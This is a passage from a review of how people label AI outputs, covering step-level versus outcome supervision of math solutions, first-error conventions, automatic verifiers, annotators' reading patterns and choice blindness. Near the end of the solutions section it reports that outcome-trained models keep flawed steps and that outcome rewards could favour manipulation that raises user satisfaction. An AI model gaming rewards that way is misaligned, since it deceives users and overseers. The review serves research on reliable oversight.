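A fifth of the problems had two annotators each. Four of the 21 annotators agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time, so the researchers discarded their work. This removed 21% of the data and left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The remaining annotators picked the same first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. Kappa is almost as high as the raw figure because two people choosing at random among several steps would seldom match. The researchers acknowledge that both numbers are slightly too high, because they measured agreement on the same problems they had used to decide which annotators to remove.

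The sample also made the task easier. To get the most from their budget, the researchers annotated only problems where the most common answer among the model's sampled solutions was wrong. Many of the solutions therefore ended in a wrong answer, from which an annotator could infer that there was a mistake to find.

Agreement was much weaker when the final answer was right. Two annotators judged 200 such solutions from each of ten models. They agreed 87% of the time on whether the working contained any mistake, but kappa was only 0.34. Some of that drop comes from kappa's correction for chance, since chance agreement here is about 80%. Still, the annotators seldom rejected the same solutions. For one model, at least one annotator rejected 18.0% of the solutions, and both rejected only 4.8%. For the model with the least flawed working, the figures were 6.8% and 0.0%.

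Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer usually comes from a fairly clear mistake, while flaws that don't change the answer are subtler. One solution to a problem about face masks multiplies the right numbers and gets the right total, but includes the phrase "there are 2 days in a day". The researchers count this as an error, though another reader might dismiss it as clumsy wording. An annotator rejected another solution because of a blank line before the answer, though the researchers thought the solution was fine.

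### Right answers from wrong working

The researchers trained the model in several ways. For the purest form of outcome supervision, the model repeatedly sampled many solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate solutions that people had written step by step. Each model then produced 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. The table gives the share of problems with a wrong final answer and, among solutions with the right answer, the share with a mistake in the working.

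| Training | Method of picking | Wrong answer | Flawed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
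| Imitation, then the same reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained only with feedback on their final answers got nearly as many answers right as models trained to imitate full solutions, but their working was flawed considerably more often. This is evidence that outcome supervision lets a model keep bad steps as long as they don't make the final answer wrong.

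It is much weaker evidence for step labels. Most of the improvement in the working came from imitating human solutions, which doesn't require anyone to mark a mistake. Only the process reward model learned from the annotators' marks. It started as a copy of the outcome reward model and was then trained on the 1,560 labeled solutions. Using it to pick solutions reduced flawed working from 4.4% to 3.5%, but two annotators so rarely rejected the same solution that a difference this small is little evidence that the marks helped.

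Uesato and colleagues trained the outcome reward model to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right, so every step of a failed solution had the label "incorrect". Surprisingly, the model's predictions matched the process labels on 85% of steps and the outcome labels on only 77%, even though it was trained on outcome labels. The researchers suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier than working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's. This supports the idea that a model can learn where faults are from labels on whole responses, at least when bad steps reliably lead to bad outcomes. They warn that the result may depend on the subject, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

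### 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems, from the MATH collection of competition problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 80 times as many step labels, with about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions.

Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The instructions defined a positive step as one that was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and that made progress toward the solution. A neutral step was also correct, reasonable and easy to check but didn't make progress, and any other step was negative. The researchers also describe neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. These descriptions don't quite match, because a labeler following the instructions could reasonably have called a misleading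 step negative. Labelers saw the correct final answer, which helped them clear up their own misunderstandings, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them toward one way of solving the problem.

In the first phase, labelers judged several continuations at each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from one of the good steps. Labelers spent a lot of time on long, repetitive solutions that made slow progress, and this phase produced only about 5% of the data. In the second phase, they judged complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, and more test questions appeared among their regular work. These checks measure whether labelers had learned the researchers' standard, not whether people agree on the faults without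 that training.

The second phase concentrated on solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in the wrong result. Only 13.2% of its solutions were correct. As in the DeepMind study, labelers usually knew there was a mistake somewhere.

Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It limits the labeling work, because without an answer to check, labelers must already look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct. It also makes the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner. Both kinds of feedback show whether every step is right, and process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake when there is one.

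In the tests, each reward model chose one of many solutions to the same problem. The process reward model chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions to each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The outcome model was trained on at least ten times as many solutions as the process model, drawn at random, while the process model was trained on the convincing failures. For a fairer test, the researchers used their large process reward model in place of human labelers. They then trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, changing only the labels. Step labels produced better reward models than whole-solution labels at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels also worked better when they came from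 the large model than when they came from checking the answer, probably because answer checking accepts solutions that are right by luck. This is good evidence that labeling the location of an error helps a reward model learn, although an AI model supplied the locations.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether process supervision produces more right answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their results, a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their findings are about choosing good solutions from those it generated.

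### Process supervision since 2023

Researchers soon looked for ways to label steps without paying people. A common automatic method has a model continue a solution several times from a given step, and counts the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, used this method with two models on the same 1,000 solutions. The two sets of labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and matched less often on longer solutions. The method measures whether a particular model can still reach the answer from a step, so it may count a wrong step as correct if the model is good at detecting its own mistakes.

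Meanwhile, developers of open models made most of their progress in mathematical reasoning with outcome supervision. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this progress to reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, with DeepSeek-R1 as the breakthrough. It also cites work in which step-level rewards gave only limited improvement over outcome rewards during reinforcement learning. So the advantage of step-level supervision that Lightman and colleagues found when choosing solutions didn't carry over easily to training the model that writes them.

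Proofs have made step labels important again. A proof has no short answer to compare with a key, so a person or model has to check every line. Pandit and colleagues give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, where the expected solution is a multi-step proof. To check proofs, researchers have moved toward general language models that write a critique of each step, instead of reward models that only score each step.

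### The first-error convention

The main argument for marking only the first wrong step is that later errors often follow from it. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) asked teachers to mark the first error in about 1,000 solutions to grade-school problems, and left later errors unlabeled to reduce ambiguity. GPT-3.5 wrote the incorrect solutions, which stood in for students' work. Two teachers annotated a tenth of the solutions, with a kappa of 0.75. That is well below the 0.915 in the DeepMind study, but far better than agreement on free spans.

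Annotators also need rules for which error counts as first. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed rules for finding the earliest error that invalidates a solution. Annotators solve the problem themselves, put the reasoning in order, and ignore later mistakes that result from the first. If a solution sets up an equation that contradicts the problem and later adds 5 + 5 + 2 to get 10, they label the setup as the error. They would label the sum if the equation were correct. When a solution splits into branches, they label the earliest violation on any branch.

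These rules give a clear target, but the researchers excluded solutions with several independent errors that annotators couldn't reliably put in order. In those solutions, it matters least which error came first, and a single label leaves out the most information. Annotators also recorded the type of the earliest error (logic, computing or expression) but not its position. Fleiss' kappa for the types ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, so annotators agreed well on what kind of mistake a solution contained, though two who both chose "logic" could have had different lines in mind.

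A longer version of the pens solution shows what each way of labeling records:

| Step | Stop at the first error | Reject everything from the first error on | Judge every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 86 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 86 − 5 = 71 | No label | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wait, 12 × 8 is 96 | No label | Wrong | Right |
| 96 − 5 = 91 | No label | Wrong | Right |

The second step contains a new mistake, since 86 − 5 is 81, and the last two steps repair the solution. Under the first rule, which Lightman and colleagues used in their second phase, these steps get no label because they come after the first mistake. Under the second rule, which Uesato and colleagues used for their training labels, they all count as wrong, whether or not they contain mistakes of their own.

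Stopping early also leaves later steps with fewer labels. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong when everything before it is right, the tenth step gets a label in only 39% of solutions that long, and the twentieth in 14%. Those labels all come from solutions with no earlier mistakes. A reward model trained on them gets no examples of a second mistake or a recovery, so it has no direct evidence about whether the end of a flawed solution corrects it or makes it worse.

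The model can still learn about late errors when they are the first in a solution, as in response B, where everything before the last step is right. A bad subtraction looks much the same in step 2 as in step 12, so some of what the model learns from early steps should transfer to later ones. The convention leaves out what happens after a mistake. Whether late steps are more prone to error in general is a separate question.

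The way Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution also matters here. They multiply together the estimated probabilities that each step is correct:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps and $p_k$ the probability for step $k$. A step with a probability of 0.1 cuts the score to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, wherever it comes in the solution. But the product includes every step after the first error, where the model had no training labels. This hardly matters if the model detects the first error, because the score is already low, but otherwise the score depends on its predictions for the later steps. Multiplying also slightly penalizes longer solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67.

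### Labeling past the first mistake

Yang and colleagues argue that the convention suits older models, which rarely recovered from a mistake, but not reasoning models that go back and check their work. They compared three existing process reward models on two sets of solutions, all with the right final answer. In the first set every step was right, and in the second the model writing the solution had made a mistake and corrected it. The best reward model accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Acceptance rates for the other two dropped more, from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

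The result shows that these reward models treat self-corrected solutions differently, but this isn't necessarily a flaw. A reward model trained to say whether every step so far is correct should reject a solution with a wrong step in it. Whether a corrected mistake should lower the score depends on what a developer wants from the score. The mistake might confuse a student reading the solution, but it wouldn't matter to someone who needs only the answer.

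The researchers' alternative has two rules. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach is right. The last column of the pens table gives the labels under these rules. They show the recovery, but the second step would be labelled wrong whether or not its subtraction was correct, so a new mistake on top of an old one still has no separate label.

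A language model applied the rules to produce 1.7 million training examples. People who checked the judgments accepted 96.3% of those by OpenAI's o1 and 66.8% of those by GPT-4o. They saw each judgment and its explanation before deciding, which probably made them more willing to agree. The reward model trained on these examples was better balanced at judging individual steps than one trained on PRM800K. The PRM800K model approved 96.3% of the correct steps, but only 64.0% of the steps it approved were correct. The new model approved 80.6% of the correct steps, and 85.0% of the steps it approved were correct. The test used the same definition of a correct step as the new model's training data, which gave that model an advantage.

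A further experiment separates the value of labeling steps after the first error from the value of having more labels. The researchers trained one reward model on all steps, one on the same solutions cut off at the first error, and one on cut-off solutions plus enough extra solutions to match the first model's number of labels. Each model then chose among 64 solutions per problem.

| Training labels | 500 MATH problems | AIME 2024 |
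|---|---|---|
| All steps | 79.2% | 23.3% |
| Up to the first error | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, same number of labels | 79.2% | 16.7% |

On the MATH problems, the advantage disappears once both models have the same number of labels. AIME is a harder competition with only 30 problems a year, so the gap between 23.3% and 16.7% is two problems. Labeling past the first mistake gets more information out of each solution, which is useful when solutions are expensive. But the experiment gives little reason to think that a reward model learns anything from these extra labels that it wouldn't learn from more first-error labels, at least for choosing the right answer. It doesn't show how well each model judged the steps after a mistake.

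### Experts on every step

Pandit and colleagues had people judge every step of solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models in 2025. They used 80 problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests, and had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps after removing unusable responses. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through an initial grading and three rounds of review, and annotators could use software and language models as aids.

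The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. By comparison, the annotators who highlighted spans in CH-Wang and colleagues' study spent a few extra seconds on each. Finding mistakes in a difficult proof takes expertise, and a judge who compares two such proofs in a few minutes can't be basing the choice on a full check.

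Annotators accepted a step only if it was correct and adequately justified, and rejected any step that depended on an earlier mistake. They accepted 58% of the steps. The reported rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced 4 solutions out of 72 with no wrong step.

The models usually began correctly, and errors appeared after a few steps, mostly in the middle. But the counts of wrong steps include steps that inherited an earlier mistake, so they overstate how often later steps introduced new ones. Some errors recorded at the end of a solution are actually omissions. If a proof failed to consider a case, no existing line contained the mistake, so under the instructions, annotators marked the conclusion as wrong.

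The researchers then tested 29 automatic verifiers on the same solutions. Their results show that locating an error is much harder than detecting one. When GPT-5 labeled every step, it found at least one fault in 93.7% of the flawed solutions. Its first "wrong" label matched the experts' first error in about 68% of them, a figure implied by the published averages. When asked only for the first wrong step, GPT-5 identified it correctly in 62.7% of the flawed solutions.

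Weaker verifiers failed mainly by approving nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B identified the first error in 1.3% of flawed solutions. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier test of finding the first error, and 37.3 on this one. The score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions and runs from 0 to 100. In one case, a solution proved a claim for a single value and then used it for all values. Human annotators caught the error, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

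Current models are much stronger than those of 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best verifiers can do now. The gap between detecting an error and locating it is more likely to last, because a verifier can detect that a conclusion doesn't follow without identifying the line where the argument fails. Human judges may have the same difficulty. The translation raters in Kocmi and colleagues' study often gave damaged text a lower score without marking the damage.

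### From solutions to prose

In a mathematical solution, the first error matters because later steps depend on it. Most prose doesn't work this way, since a dull opening paragraph doesn't make the third paragraph false, and a reader may object most to something near the end. Marking only the first fault in an essay would single out early faults for no good reason. The convention makes more sense for passages such as a legal argument or a diagnosis, where a wrong premise undermines what follows.

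Annotators in mathematics also usually knew that a solution contained an error before they started looking for it. Someone comparing two pieces of travel advice has no final answer to check, so agreement on solutions with correct final answers, where kappa was 0.34, is a better guide to how well judges would agree about prose. Even those solutions could be judged against a standard of correctness that advice often lacks.

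Training results from mathematics may not carry over to other settings either. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behavior can improve the outcome that people rate, and they give the example of manipulation that makes users report greater satisfaction. An outcome reward model would then learn to reward the manipulative step. Feedback on that step could prevent this, but only if the annotator recognized the manipulation.

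Asking for a verdict on every unit carries over to prose when the question has a checkable answer, such as whether a source supports a sentence. It works less well for questions about tone, emphasis or usefulness, perhaps partly because many sentences in prose would be what PRM800K labels neutral, meaning valid but not very helpful. Lightman and colleagues could largely ignore that label in mathematics, since their process model solved 78.2% of the problems when they treated neutral steps as right and 77.4% when they treated them as wrong.

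## Where judges look before they decide

A judge comparing two chatbot responses doesn't have to finish either one, whereas someone checking a proof step by step has to look at every line. A sentence the judge never read can't have put the judge off, so records of what people read can rule out some places for the fault, even when the judge explains nothing. Three research groups have recorded people reading AI responses and choosing between them, one with a mouse, one with a webcam and a mouse, and one with a laboratory eye tracker.

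### Reading through a blur

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked annotators' reading without special equipment. They blurred all the text on the page except the part under the mouse cursor, so the cursor's path showed roughly what each person was reading. They took 1,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of conversations with a 2022 AI assistant, leaving out the longest tenth, and recruited 300 people online. Each person judged ten pairs, so every pair had three annotators. The responses averaged about 136 words and were placed on the left or right at random. The researchers named the resulting dataset PreferRead.

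Annotators rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response, but skipped more and more toward the end. They also skipped more words in the response they rejected than in the one they chose, averaging 21.7 and 15.6 words respectively. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people often decide without finishing the responses.

The software counted a word as read only if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds, because a cursor crosses many words on its way to somewhere else. By this measure, annotators read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. Some unread words are no cause for concern, since readers don't need to dwell on "a" or "the". But the threshold is about half the average reading time per word, which was between 315 and 340 milliseconds, so this measure can't distinguish skimming from not reading.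 Someone who read the first half of a response at 300 milliseconds per word and the second half at 150 would be counted as having read none of the second half.

De Langis and colleagues don't define a skipped word. If 45% of the words in an average response went unread, that is about 60 words, far more than the averages of 16 and 22 skipped words. Their count must use a narrower definition, perhaps words the cursor never touched. The rise in skipping toward the end is therefore more informative than the exact averages.

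Length could also affect the comparison, because a longer response has more words to skip. The reported averages are 142 words for chosen responses and 130 for rejected ones, so length alone should have led to more skipping in the chosen responses. Relative to those averages, annotators skipped about 11% of the chosen response and 17% of the rejected one. However, the averages are probably based on the original dataset's labels, which the new annotators agreed with only 59% of the time. In some pairs, annotators may also have rejected the longer response because it rambled, which would raise the number of skipped words. Adjusting for the two lengths in each pair would show how much length matters.

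The blur probably encourages skipping. On an ordinary page, a reader can glance at the last paragraph to see whether it adds anything, but here each glance meant dragging the cursor along a line. In a pilot survey with 68 replies, 20 people mentioned the mouse, and seven of them complained that it slowed them down. People reading normal text may therefore look at more of the ending than these annotators did.

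### Going back before choosing

In 54% of trials, annotators returned to a part of the page they had already read, counting only visits of at least a second. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1%, and to the response they rejected in 25.4%. Of those who went back to anything, 74.0% returned to their chosen response last.

The researchers interpret this as a final check on the winner. If so, many annotators went back to check that one response was good enough, and fewer to check that the other was bad. Some of these last visits may instead have occurred because annotators used the same mouse to read and to choose, though the one-second rule should remove most visits in which the cursor only passed over the text.

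Some annotators may barely have looked at one of the responses. Reading the prompt and then both responses takes two moves between sections, and going back to any of them takes at least one more. If everyone had read all three sections and 54% had gone back, the average would have been at least 2.54 moves, but it was 2.47. If the same one-second rule applies to both figures, annotators in a few percent of trials must have spent less than a second on the prompt or on one of the responses.

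The three annotators often disagreed about the winner, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. Those who agreed had re-read more often, while those who disagreed had switched between the two responses more often and read slightly more slowly. Difficult pairs would cause slow reading, indecision and disagreement, so these results don't show that any way of reading makes judgments more reliable.

Annotators who agreed read an average of 58% of the words, and those who disagreed read 57%. The researchers take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily make judgments worse. But agreement is a poor test of whether people missed something at the end, because two judges who both stop early can't disagree about text that neither has read. In the pens example, two judges who dislike the opening hedge and skip the last few words will both choose response B without noticing the wrong answer.

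De Langis and colleagues also compared which words pairs of annotators dwelt on. The overlap, calculated as for highlighted spans, was 0.16 for pairs who agreed on the winner and 0.13 for pairs who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. Two people who each picked 28% of the words at random would also score about 0.16. People who reach the same verdict may therefore have dwelt on largely different words, much as annotators who agreed on a winner highlighted different spans.

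### Two responses side by side

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded people reading unblurred text. Online workers picked topics they wanted to know more about and asked language models at least three questions on each. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. In about half the tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker said which response was better before asking the next question. The dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks by 59 workers, although 27 of them did 80% of the work.

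On average, people paid most attention to the early part of a response, but the exact place differed between the left and right responses. Their gaze concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response, and on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines in the left-hand one. The opening of the right response and the end of the left response's first line are both near the middle of the screen, so some of this pattern may come from people resting their eyes between the two texts, or from errors in the webcam estimates, rather than from the wording.

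Where people looked also depended on the length of the response. In medium and long responses, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved on slowly. In short responses, they reached the end quickly and then reread, and a large share of their attention fell on the ending. So people don't always neglect endings, but the page layout makes both results harder to interpret. The rating questions were directly below the responses, so people may have looked at the last lines on their way to the questions. People also had to scroll through longer responses in a box, which made the later parts harder to reach.

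These averages also hide large differences between people. Some read steadily to the end, some read to a certain point and then turned back, and some barely read the response.

Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which response people would choose. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the responses, which seldom contained errors that a reader new to the topic would notice. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached 64% when it also used measures of how people read, including gaze and mouse measures. It reached 63% without the gaze measures and 61% without the mouse measures.

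The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measures using all 695 side-by-side comparisons, including those on which they later tested the predictions. This let information about the right answers leak into the test. A random forest that used every measure reached 61%. That is still better than the text-only models, so the way people read seems to contain some information about their choice.

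Most of this information is about which response people read more, and little is about where the fault was. People tended to prefer the response they had read further into and spent more time on. The researchers also divided each reading into 20 periods and calculated the reader's average position in the response during each one. Most of these averages, apart from those for the beginning and end of the reading, were not useful enough to keep.

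The researchers also trained eight small language models with DPO, using the predicted preferences as labels. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions that used mouse data but not gaze data improved the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text and 0.11 for the workers' actual choices. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate, but the improvement was only 0.19. Knowing more about what people preferred doesn't seem to explain the gains, because their actual choices would then have worked best. Chang and colleagues suggest that the predictions did better because they came with a level of confidence, which the training method could take into account.

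### One response at a time in the laboratory

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker, which measures gaze more precisely than a webcam. It recorded the eyes of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, 60 times a second as they read responses. The researchers selected 360 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public dataset whose volunteers had ranked several responses to each prompt, and used the two responses furthest apart in the ranking. Readers saw and rated one response at a time, then chose between the two. The responses averaged 58 words, and readers' eyes rested on only about half of those words.

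Readers spent more time per word on rejected responses and looked at the words in them more often, though the differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the two other studies, people read more of the response they preferred. The findings may be compatible because the measures differ. The chosen responses here were longer, so they could have received more reading time in total but less per word. Unlike people in the other studies, these readers also couldn't move back and forth between the responses.

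A bigger problem is that "rejected" refers to the original volunteers' ranking. The readers' own choices matched that ranking in only 58% of trials, and in only 42% for one of the eight groups, so readers often preferred the "rejected" response. The results therefore show how people read responses that someone else ranked low, and only indirectly how they read those they rejected themselves.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also compared simulated reading times, using a model that predicts how long people look at each word of a text. The model had no information about anyone's preferences, but it also predicted more time per word on the rejected responses, with a difference a little over half as large as the human one. Some of the extra time may therefore come from words that are slower to read. In a smaller set of pairs with unanimous annotations, the difference in human reading times remained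 but the simulated difference was no longer distinguishable from chance, so the wording may not explain all of the extra time.

The researchers did not analyze how attention changed from the beginning of a response to the end, so their study provides no evidence on whether readers skip endings. The dataset records where readers looked word by word, so other researchers could do this analysis.

### Whether early or late evidence counts more

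Even when people read everything, they may weight the beginning and end differently. Early evidence has more influence in a primacy effect, and late evidence has more in a recency effect. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model in 1992 to predict when each effect occurs.

In the model, people start from a current belief and adjust it for new evidence. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes its central assumption, a contrast effect in which negative evidence weakens a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive evidence strengthens it less. A simple version shows how this produces recency. A judge's opinion of a response runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. A good sentence moves it 40% of the way to 1, and a bad sentence moves it 40% of the way to 0. If the good sentence comes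 first, the opinion rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.42. If the bad one comes first, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58, so the same two sentences leave a better impression when the good one comes last. Under this rule, order makes no difference when all the evidence is good or all of it is bad.

The predictions for a mixture of good and bad evidence depend on when people give their judgment and how complex the task is, as Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, set out:

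| Task | Judging after each item | Judging once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Complex | Recency | Recency |

In a simple task, people who judge once at the end form an impression from the first items and adjust it once for everything else, so the first items have more weight. In a complex task, remembering and combining all the evidence at the end takes too much effort, so people update their opinion as they go, before anyone asks for it. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected long series to favor early items, because people become less sensitive to new ones.

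Experiments support some of these predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence was mixed, even after participants received training on the task. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defense. Those who judged guilt after every piece put its probability at 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and at 48% when the defense's came last. Those who judged only after each side's full set showed no clear effect of order, although the model predicts recency for a task this complex. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second all at once, again with no clear effect of order.

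Applying this model to AI responses is an inference, because a sentence in a response is not a separate piece of evidence like a witness statement. An annotator usually chooses once, after reading, which corresponds to the last column of the table. For a short, simple question like the one about pens, the model predicts that the hedge at the beginning would get extra weight. In a long, difficult response, either end could get extra weight, depending on whether complexity or length matters more. Annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study marked faults before choosing a winner, which is closer to judging after each item and might increase the influence of faults near the end.

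All of these predictions assume that judges read the evidence. If they skip the end of a response, its last sentences have no influence, whatever weight the model gives them. An experiment could separate the effect of skipping a sentence from the effect of giving it less weight by placing the same fault in the first or last sentence, recording whether each judge read it, and comparing how often the response lost.

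### From looking to blaming

One annotator in PreferRead compared two responses to a question about flavorings for beef patties. The annotator spent a long time on a strange remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon, then chose the response that contained it. Someone who took the longest look as a sign of the fault would have marked the wrong response. People may look longer at words because they are odd, difficult, funny or important, and the recordings don't show which.

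Stopping early is just as hard to interpret. An annotator may stop because they have found the fault, because the text is dull, or to save effort.

Annotators also skipped words near the end of the responses they chose, which is hard to explain by faults they found in those responses. But they may have found a serious error in the rejected response and seen no need to finish the chosen one.

The data also count against the idea that people save effort regardless of what they are reading. Annotators skipped more of the losing response than of the winning one. If they had always stopped after the same number of words, and their choice hadn't depended on how much they had read, they would have skipped about as much of each. But skipping could also cause a response to lose, since an annotator who gets tired and stops before its best part is more likely to reject it. Chang and colleagues' finding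 that people prefer the response they read further into has the same ambiguity.

The data don't rule out dullness as an explanation. A boring response would lead people both to stop reading and to reject it, even if no particular sentence was at fault. The place where an annotator stopped would then mark where they lost patience, and the cause might be everything before it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the text and the incentives. They could show some annotators a response with an obvious error in the second sentence and others the same response without the error. If people stop because they have found a fault, those who see the error should stop sooner. To test whether people stop because the text is dull, researchers could make the middle of the response livelier without changing its content. To test whether people stop to save effort, they could pay a bonus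 for correct answers to questions about the last paragraph. De Langis and colleagues suggest such questions to get annotators to finish reading. If the questions also changed which response people preferred, that would show that text near the end affects preferences when people read it.

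## Whether the reasons judges give are the reasons they chose

Reading traces show what a judge looked at, but not which part of it mattered. A written reason or a highlighted span is evidence of what mattered only if the judge knows what caused the choice and reports it. Researchers have tested whether judges do this by changing something without telling them, such as which response is on the screen or how confident the text sounds, and noting the reasons they give.

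### Defending the rejected response

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, showed annotators the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses from a public preference dataset. For ten of the pairs, annotators then saw a new page with one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to justify the choice in writing. In four of those ten cases, the response shown was the one they had rejected. The page didn't include the other response or say which had been A or B, so annotators could notice the swap only by remembering what they had just read.

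Annotators objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. Of the 50 people, 39 never objected. Wu then sorted the justifications by which response they described:

| Content of the justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this is not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Describes the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Describes the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
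| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One annotator compared two responses to a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, and picked the one that explained the name through Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning. The justification page instead showed the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised this as specific and accurate information, and cited the remark about brightness. That remark appeared only in the rejected response, so it can't have been the reason for the original choice.

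The 42 justifications of this kind are the clearest evidence of invented reasons. The rest of the undetected trials are harder to interpret. An annotator who describes the original choice may remember the real reason and not have reread the page, and one who writes "Good response. I like it" may not have reread it either. The 91% therefore measures how often people did not object, and the 21% is closer to how often they gave a reason that could not have been theirs. The 21% is approximate, because language models sorted the justifications, with a manual check, and a second round of rating moved 13 of them to a different class.

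The experiment provides much more evidence about the reasons people give for their choices than about the choices themselves. The responses were swapped after people chose, and nobody swaps responses in ordinary annotation, so the label would still record what the annotator picked. Wu, however, treats an undetected swap as a corrupted training label.

### Earlier experiments and a challenge to them

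Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. An annotator who leans toward the response on the right would probably also attribute the choice to something in the text, since the form covers nothing else.

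Philosophers still dispute what the stockings experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of it are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might, for instance, accurately report what they thought about each pair but have no way of observing that the pair's position had influenced them.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, introduced the swap and called the result "choice blindness". They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. People objected at once in only 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%). Some justified their choice by a feature found only in the photograph they had been handed. Others must have been describing their original choice. One praised a smile while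 holding a picture of a solemn face.

People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. The researchers mention a radical reading in which this casts doubt on ordinary explanations too. The similarity means a reader can't identify the invented reasons by how they sound, but it doesn't show how many ordinary reasons are invented.

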